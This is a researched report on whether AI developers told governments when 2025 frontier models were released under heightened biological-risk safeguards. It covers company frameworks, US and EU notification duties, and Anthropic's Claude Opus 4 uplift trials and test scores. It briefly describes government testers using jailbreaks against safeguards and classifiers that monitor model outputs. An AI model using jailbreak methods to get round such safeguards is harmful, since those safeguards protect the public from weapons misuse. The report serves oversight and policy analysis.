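# Whether governments were informed when frontier AI models reached elevated biological risk levels in 2025

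## What it means for a government to be informed of a biological risk level

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and their developers test new ones for how much they could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Between May and August 2025, three developers released models for which they could no longer confidently rule out such help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user, on 17 July. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that tests several hypotheses in parallel, on 1 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Each company publicly announced extra protections along with its model. Whether it also told a government, and what it said, are separate questions, and "informed" can refer to several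 different events.

### Safety frameworks and the three thresholds

All three companies made their decisions under a safety framework, a policy that a developer writes for itself and publishes. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, the capability level at which it will strengthen its protections, and what those protections must achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, calls the level a "Capability Threshold" and the protections "Required Safeguards". These safeguards consist of deployment measures, which keep users from extracting dangerous help, and security measures, which keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone run the model without protections. Anthropic's default protections in early 2025 were ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2),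 and the stricter set above them is the ASL-3 Standard.

AI companies decide internally whether a model has reached an elevated biological risk level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has the company's governance councils approve the response. None of these procedures gives government officials a role in the decision, so a government has to learn of it in some other way.

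Developers' biological thresholds are similar. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a convergence among developers on "non-expert uplift", the extra ability that a non-expert gains from the model.

Anthropic's threshold is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The wording in an appendix to the policy is "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so, read literally, help with a single stage would count. Anthropic compares what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but start without specialised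 expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in a note that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

OpenAI's threshold is High capability in biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide.

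Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without mitigations. Its biological threshold is the CCL called CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that a model reaches this level if it can give a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, and that help makes the actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that serve both legitimate research and weapons work.

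| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High capability | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Help towards what | Making or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Causing a mass casualty event, by way of dual-use protocols |
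| Baseline for comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No use of generative AI |
| What prompts stronger protections | Failure to show that the model is far enough below the threshold | A judgement by company leaders, informed by test scores | A result at the alert threshold, followed by a risk assessment |

Because of these differences, a model that helped a novice produce a known pathogen, but not spread it, would meet OpenAI's definition and arguably not the main wording of Anthropic's. The definitions are also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that OpenAI's wording could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic similarly writes that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. A government told only that a model is "high risk" would therefore need to know which definition the company was using.

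Google DeepMind's scale also includes an alert threshold. The company runs "early warning evaluations" on its strongest models, and a result at the alert threshold means the model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind then assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which can include new protections before anyone has determined whether the model has reached the CCL. These were the rules in August 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its CCL definitions that September and added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026.

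### Precautionary treatment

In all four releases, the developer applied the protections of the higher level as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached that level. Each developer's framework allows this. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently below a threshold, it must "act as though the model has surpassed" it. A footnote adds that there may be a substantial period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

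Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4 that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the ASL-3 Standard. It chose to launch the model under that standard anyway, as its policy allows, and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests put the model below the threshold.

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. But it said its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and a series of small improvements could bring a model to that level even if no single one looked important. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same formula for gpt-5-thinking, the deeper reasoning model within the GPT-5 system. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and released it with additional mitigations because it could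 not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

The word "reached" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that a model has the dangerous capability, or only that the company has switched on the protections meant for models that have it. None of the four announcements amounts to a finding that a novice could, or could not, build a weapon with the model's help, so it would be wrong to treat these cases as either confirmed dangers or false alarms. A duty to tell a government when a model "reaches" a level may also not apply to a model that the developer only treats as if it had reached that level.

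### The two government institutes

Company documents from this period repeatedly mention two public bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was renamed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, between the releases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both employ technical staff who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

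Neither body was a regulator in 2025, and neither could fine a developer or compel it to hand over a model or hold back a release. Companies worked with them voluntarily, which in practice gave developers considerable say over which version of a model the testers saw, for how long, and with which protections switched on. Informing an institute also does not necessarily inform the rest of government. What testers in London learn under a confidentiality agreement does not automatically reach ministers, let alone officials in Washington, and what CAISI learns may not reach the agencies that would respond to a biological attack.

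### Five ways a government can come to know

The easiest way for a government to be informed is to read the public announcement. Developers usually accompany a major release with a system card or model card, which describes the model, its testing and the reasons for releasing it. All four decisions appeared in such documents or in an accompanying post, where any official could read them the day they were published. OpenAI also included the ChatGPT Agent decision in a summary of a few paragraphs on its website. But an official who relies on the announcement learns of the decision no earlier than the public does, and learns less than the company knows. OpenAI's card contains only a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, and Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

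A government body can also test how well a model's safeguards hold. Its testers try to get forbidden answers out of the model, for example with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats the model's refusals. A successful attack may also reveal something about the model's abilities, but measuring those abilities is a separate exercise.

That exercise is capability testing, and it usually requires a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's capabilities and its safety training separately. For the capability tests, it gave biosecurity experts a helpful-only version and asked them to attempt hazardous tasks. To test the safety training, it had biologists with doctorates try to extract information it had trained the model to withhold. A government institute that ran only the second kind of test would learn little about how much the model could help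 a novice.

Even capability testing does not tell a government what the developer has concluded. The institute can form its own view, perhaps a better one, but the company defines the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it using evidence that outside testers may never see. OpenAI describes its determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The two conclusions can also differ because testers often work on an early version of a model, while the company decides later, on a newer one.

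A developer can close that gap by giving the government its own test results, its verdict on the model's risk level, or both. Test scores do not show where the company sets its risk threshold or whether it has judged the model to be above it, and a verdict without the results gives officials nothing to check it against.

Formal notice is a developer's explicit statement to a government body that a model has reached a risk threshold, or that the developer is treating it as having done so. This is narrower than a general exchange of information. A one-line email with no data would qualify, whether it arrived before or after the model's release, because someone in government would have received a statement of the model's risk status and could be held to have known it.

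A government can test a model before release without being told its biological risk level. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a government institute two weeks in March to try to break the safeguards of an unreleased model with its refusals intact. The testers find two jailbreaks, and the developer fixes both. In April, a panel inside the company studies results from a helpful-only version, which the institute never had, and decides to treat the model as above its biological threshold. In May, the company publishes a system card that truthfully mentions the institute's testing. The testers never measured the model's capability, saw none of the panel's results, and learned of the decision from the card, but a reader could easily conclude that the government knew about the biological risk before release. A company might also send a ministry a letter announcing its decision without anyone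 in that government ever using the model.

### What public silence can prove

A notice may be confidential, so the lack of a public record does not prove that a developer gave none. Confidential notice is plausible in biology because the details of a dangerous-capability test could themselves help an attacker. Two of the companies had frameworks that provided for private disclosure. Anthropic treated its list of worrying CBRN capabilities as sensitive but planned to share it with AI safety institutes, and Google DeepMind made any disclosure to governments subject to confidentiality and security measures. The claim that a company gave no notice therefore needs further evidence, such as an admission by the company, a denial by the government body concerned that it received notice, or the release of their correspondence.

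If a company names its outside testers and no government body is among them, that is weak evidence that none took part. The evidence is even weaker when the company doesn't name its testers. Google DeepMind, for example, said only that "a small set of specialist independent groups" did the external testing of Deep Think.

Anthropic ended its account of the ASL-3 decision with a promise to keep working with "partners in government and civil society", and OpenAI's framework provides for feedback from the US government when the company assesses which capabilities are dangerous. These are general statements about cooperation, and neither establishes that any official heard about a particular model. When a company specifically reports that it told a government, it has an interest in having done so, and confirmation from the government would make the claim considerably stronger.

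## Legal duties and company promises to notify governments before and during 2025

When the four models came out, no US federal law specifically required their developers to tell the government what they had found about biological risk. Such a duty had existed until 20 January 2025, four months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. After it ended, US officials depended on voluntary agreements and on whatever each company had promised in its safety framework. The European Union began to apply a notification duty on 2 August 2025, after three of the four models had been released.

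### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

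Covered companies had to report their training plans, who held a model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The order assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on such tests. Until NIST did so, a company had to hand over the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on "lowering the barrier to entry" for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, and describe the safety measures it had taken. The companies' biological thresholds concern much the same risk, since they also deal with help to people who lack expertise.

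The order's interim provision required companies to report the results of any biological tests they had run, but it did not require them to run any. A company also did not have to give formal notice of whether it considered a model above a threshold, so an official who received the test results and a description of mitigations might not have learned the company's own conclusion.

The duty also depended on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A chatbot trained with less than 10^26 operations was not covered, no matter how well it did on biological tests. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, no model in use when Biden signed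 the order had reportedly reached the 10^26 threshold. The briefing cites an analysis updated on 6 May 2025 that found only one model above it, xAI's Grok-3.

Even if the order had not been revoked, it might not have covered the models released that summer, so the revocation alone may not explain why nobody had to report on them. The question remains open because the analysis predates all four releases and the developers did not publish how much computing power they had used.

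The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, consulting private AI laboratories among others. The Secretary then had to report to the president on which types of model might pose such risks, with recommendations for overseeing them. A laboratory might well have discussed its own models with officials during this work, but this part of the order did not set up a running record of individual models.

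### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

To carry out the reporting duty, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have turned this single survey into regular reporting, with comments due a month later.

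Under the proposal published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to email BIS every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to resubmit any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time.

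The questions had to cover red-team results, the measures taken in response, and other information about a model's safety or about risks "that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS wrote in its explanation that the government needed to know about any potentially dangerous capabilities developers had identified. BIS could have asked a company whether it was treating a model as above its biological threshold, but the proposal did not require the company to report that decision unless BIS asked.

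The timetable would not have guaranteed notice before a release either. Suppose a company had notified BIS of a training run on 15 April 2025 and answered the bureau's questions by early May. If its testers then found worrying biological results in mid-May and it released the model on 22 May, the next scheduled notification would have fallen on 15 July, nearly eight weeks after the release. A release on 7 August would have come soon after the July notification, but the 30 days for answering BIS's questions could still have ended after the release. BIS could have sent further questions between the quarterly dates, and a company could have told the bureau sooner. But the proposal was designed to survey an industry, and it did not require companies to wait for the government before releasing a model.

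BIS promised to treat all submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. If a company reported biological test results in answer to the 2024 survey, there would normally be no public record of it. The public therefore cannot tell how much Washington learned about biological risk from mandatory reporting in 2024, or what information it lost when the reporting stopped.

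### The revocation, and whether any federal duty remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, before BIS had finalised its rule. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order among several dozen items and gives no explanation specific to AI. It also required two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirements on AI models and computing clusters as "no longer in force".

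The Defense Production Act itself remained law. As BIS had pointed out in its proposal, the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The administration could in principle have used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind about a particular model in the summer of 2025, but the power did not oblige companies to report anything unless the government requested it.

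Two other federal measures from the same period might look like substitutes, but neither was.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export-control rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a client note from the law firm Thompson Hine, reports that the department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before certain compliance requirements were due to take effect, and that officials had instructions not to enforce it. The announcement came nine days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The control applied to the export of weights, so a company could have complied without telling anyone the results of a biological test.

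A White House national security memorandum of October 2024, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered biological testing. According to the Center for Health Security's (2024) summary, it gave the US AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models before their public deployment, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. The 180 days ran out in late April 2025. The memorandum told the institute to seek access, but companies remained free to refuse. Trump's January order also put all Biden-era national security memoranda under review, with recommendations for rescission due within 45 days.

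Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law, and none established broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of certain large models to test them before release, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The United Kingdom had no general AI statute either. British regulators applied existing law sector by sector, so UK AISI had no statutory notification scheme to rely on when it asked companies for access.

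A developer could still have had a narrower duty to notify, for instance under a contract with a government customer. Such a contract would bind only its parties, and its terms may not be public.

### Voluntary agreements and the first joint tests

The US institute had meanwhile obtained access to models through separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind was not part of the announcement.

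Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The announcement covers access and joint research but does not mention companies reporting that a model has reached a risk threshold. The memoranda may contain more specific terms, but as publicly described they provide for pre-deployment testing, and further evidence is needed to establish formal notice.

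These arrangements survived the change of administration, at least in outline. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, he made it industry's primary government contact for AI testing, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with companies and running unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. So by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, companies had an obvious office in Washington to notify of a biological finding, though no law required them to do so.

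The institutes' first joint test shows how much a government could learn under such arrangements, and how much of that it might publish. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published a technical report on 19 November. They covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests. The published biology results came only from the American institute, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out. The British institute may still have had biological results and shared them privately.

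The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* highlighted the model's results when testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which are software for analysing biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. With these tools, the model could match human experts and at times do better. The Center, an advocacy group, considered the results alarming. They are relevant to biological risk, but a high score on research questions does not by itself show that a model could lead to the events described in the companies' thresholds. A model may analyse sequences as well as a specialist and still be of little use to a novice who cannot carry out the laboratory work. A model that scores poorly might also help a novice considerably, because the novice might gain most from patient troubleshooting, which a test of research questions would not measure.

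In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They again tested biology, among other areas. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they reported how the model performed on research tasks and did not present the results as a judgment of whether it was safe to release.

These reports are the baseline for 2025. For each model, two government bodies confirmed that they had tested it before release, including its biological capabilities, and published their methods and results under their own names, so readers did not have to rely on the developer's account. However, neither company treated its model as above its biological threshold. The reports therefore set no precedent for what a government would publish, or what a company would tell the government, once a developer could no longer rule out that its model could seriously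 help someone develop a biological weapon.

At a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies were still to share more with "trusted actors", including their home governments or a body appointed by them, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models.

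The commitment about sensitive details matters for biological findings, which companies often withhold from the public. It is reasonable to expect a signatory to tell its home government more about a dangerous-capability test than it publishes in a system card. But the commitment sets no deadline and does not specifically mention models reaching a threshold, and "as appropriate" leaves the judgement to the company. A signatory that shared its general testing methods with officials once a year could plausibly claim to have met the commitment. It is also unclear which government the commitment means for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

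### What the companies had promised in their own frameworks

Of the three developers, Anthropic had made the most definite promise. Section 7.2 of the policy in force from 14 May 2025 commits Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if one of its models needs more protection than the ASL-2 Standard provides. The clause does not name the entity, so a notice to CAISI's predecessor would satisfy it, and presumably so would one to the Department of Energy or the White House. It also sets no deadline and does not specify what the notice must contain, so the company could comply with the wording by sending a one-line notice after the release.

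The policy specifies when Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must be notified and what they must receive, but its clause on notifying governments specifies neither. The Trust is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that the ASL-3 safeguards are adequate and that deployment should go ahead, they must share that decision with the board and the Trust "before moving forward", along with the underlying Safeguards Report and any feedback on it.

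The clause applies if a model "requires" stronger protections, which is ambiguous when a company adopts them as a precaution. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. On a narrow reading, the promise to give notice would not apply until the company had made that determination. The rest of the policy better supports a broader reading. Its glossary describes the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required when Anthropic cannot certify a model as suitable for ASL-2, in line with the policy's precautionary rule. If doubt is enough to require the protections, it should also be enough to require notice. However, the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer settle questions of interpretation.

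Footnote 18 is attached to Anthropic's promise to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model. If Anthropic continues training a model or releases it only to a limited group, rather than deploying it publicly, it expects that it "will likely instead share evaluation details" with a relevant US government entity. This goes further than the main clause because it covers test results as well as the fact that a model needs more protection. It is also weaker, because it is an expectation and not a promise, and it did not apply to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released to the public.

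In footnote 20, Anthropic says it plans to share its list of worrying CBRN capabilities with AI safety institutes, among others. An institute with the list would know what Anthropic was testing for, and could make far better use of a short notice that a model had raised concern. It would not learn from the list how any particular model had performed. The footnote refers to "institutes" without naming a country, so the plan could include UK AISI, whereas the notice clause covers only the United States.

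Only Anthropic could enforce the promise. The company could amend its policy with board approval, provided it published the new version before the changes took effect. It had also promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had kept to the policy's "main procedural commitments". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic had sent a notice, but the company expected to revise the list of commitments under review, and the policy does not specify whether government notice would be on it.

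Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 sets a higher threshold for sharing information. If the company assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share information with appropriate government authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. The information may include the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the evaluations, and the company's plans for mitigation. The framework describes this information more fully than Anthropic does, and it does not limit the recipients to the United States.

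But the clause would rarely apply to a model that the company had decided to release. A result at the alert threshold does not trigger it, because Google DeepMind has not yet assessed that the model has reached the CCL. Reaching the CCL does not trigger it either if the company believes its mitigations have dealt with the risk, and if the company did not believe this, it would have good reason not to release the model. Google DeepMind would therefore break no promise in its framework if it did not tell governments about an alert in biology.

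OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has no comparable clause committing the company to notify a government when its leaders decide to treat a model as High capability. It does provide for publishing information about test results and safeguards when OpenAI releases a major model, and for outside parties to evaluate capabilities or stress-test safeguards in some circumstances. OpenAI could still notify a government voluntarily or under its arrangements with the US institute. But if there is no record that it did so for ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, that would not show a breach of the framework.

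| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "Will notify" | Aims to share information | No government notice clause |
| Trigger | A model requires protections above ASL-2 | A model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | None |
| Recipient | A relevant US government entity | Appropriate government authorities | None named |
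| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Content | Not specified | May include model details, evaluation results and mitigation plans | Not specified |

The same finding would have created different obligations for different companies. Suppose each company had tested an identical model, could not rule out that it gave novices serious help towards a biological weapon, and released it with stronger safeguards. On the better reading of its policy, Anthropic would have had to notify the US government. Google DeepMind would probably not have had to, because it would have regarded the risk as mitigated, and OpenAI's framework would not have required it. Any comparison of how open the companies were with governments in 2025 has to allow for this, since only Anthropic had made a definite promise that outsiders could hold it to.

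### The European Union's duty from 2 August 2025

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the American Executive Order 14110.

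Under Article 52 of the act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once a model meets the condition or the developer knows that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and so before anyone can test the finished model for biological risk. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

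The duty to notify the Commission depends on the computing power used to train a model, so two models trained with the same amount require the same notification even if only one can guide a novice through producing a pathogen. An alarming test result does not start the two-week notification period. A record that a company had notified the Commission would therefore show only that the company had a very large model, and would not be formal notice of biological risk.

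Biological findings are covered by a separate, voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risks assessed, the evaluation results, the mitigations, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Every signatory must assess CBRN risk. The report is generally due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, with limited room for delay. This is closer to formal notice than anything in force in the United States that summer, since the AI Office would receive both the test results and the developer's reasoning. The code does not require developers to send a copy to the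 US or UK government.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

| Release | Date | Position under the EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Before the duty applied; transition until August 2027 |
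| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | Before the duty applied; transition until August 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | One day before the duty applied; transition until August 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Five days after the duty began to apply |

The table assumes that each model was available in the EU on its release date and counted as a separate model, though the second assumption may not hold for a product built on an earlier model. On those assumptions, GPT-5 is the only one of the four that did not qualify for the transition period. OpenAI had to notify the Commission if it trained GPT-5 with more than 10^25 operations, which seems very likely for a flagship model of that year. The deadline did not depend on the release date. If the model had already passed the threshold before 2 August, the two-week notification period would have ended by about mid-August at the latest.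 As a signatory of the code, OpenAI would also have been expected to send the AI Office a Model Report covering biological risk. The Commission could not impose fines for another year, so it had to rely on cooperation until then.

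## May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Only Anthropic had firmly promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection, so a missing notice would matter more for Anthropic than for the other companies. Whether the promise applied to Claude Opus 4 depends on what Anthropic had learned about the model by its release on 22 May 2025. Its tests had not shown that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon, but the company could not rule this out.

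### How Anthropic reached its decision

Anthropic began planning ASL-3 protections before it had final test results for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only the ASL-2 Standard. But that model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start finding their faults early.

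The most important new deployment measure was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor a user's messages and the main model's answers in real time and block those that would help with a weapon. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

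Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests and also covers a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some helpful-only versions. Because different snapshots did best in different fields, the company compiled all their scores in an internal capabilities report. The public card mostly gives results for the final model, so the internal report may contain higher scores.

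Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote the capabilities report, and its Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised it. The company also consulted outside experts on the final results before its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision.

Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations. If a model does badly on these, the company can be confident that it lacks the dangerous capability. A good result removes that confidence but does not prove that the model has the capability. Proving that requires a "rule-in" evaluation, which is harder to run and usually involves human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for both models, which made an inconclusive result for Claude Opus 4 more likely.

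### The weapons-acquisition trial

The test closest to the wording of CBRN-3 was a controlled trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who could use any software but received no hints about which tools would help. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric that covered the key steps of acquisition.

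| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control (internet only) | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

The uplift factor is the average score of a group with Claude divided by the average score of the control group. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was tested in an earlier round of the trial, and its uplift was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 may be too low, because Anthropic used an early snapshot that was probably less capable than the final model.

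Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, within the acceptable range, and all the participants' plans contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3.

That caution was reasonable because the trial was so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Claude Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of 2.86×, just over the limit. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually strong or weak plans could shift the average by that much.

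The trial was also much better suited to showing that a model was below the risk threshold than that it was above it. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have given an uplift of only 4×, short of the 5× threshold. Anthropic had also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two average scores, it was out of reach too, since perfect plans would have scored only 0.75 above the control group. Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether the model passed CBRN-3 therefore doesn't mean that this trial could have proved it did but failed to.

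Anthropic calls trials of written plans "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. It kept a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative. The trial would therefore tend to overstate the danger, although Anthropic also reported that some of the experts it surveyed think people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill as a barrier. The company was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. Its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, and it had funded longer studies of the question.

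### The other biological tests

The remaining tests for CBRN-3 gave mixed results. Anthropic had set a mark in advance for most of them.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks that the model carries out with software tools | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on the first, 72% on the second |
| Conversations with biosecurity specialists over three days | None; the specialists wrote a report | Substantially more risk in parts of the acquisition process, but critical errors remained |
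| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and also evades the screening of orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | No full success |

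The virology tasks gave the strongest evidence of danger. Anthropic had developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science to cover the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, including workflow design and laboratory protocols. The model scored 83% on the first task, above the threshold meant to confirm the ASL-3 capability. Anthropic wrote that the results on both tasks increased its level of concern, but it did not treat the first score as conclusive.

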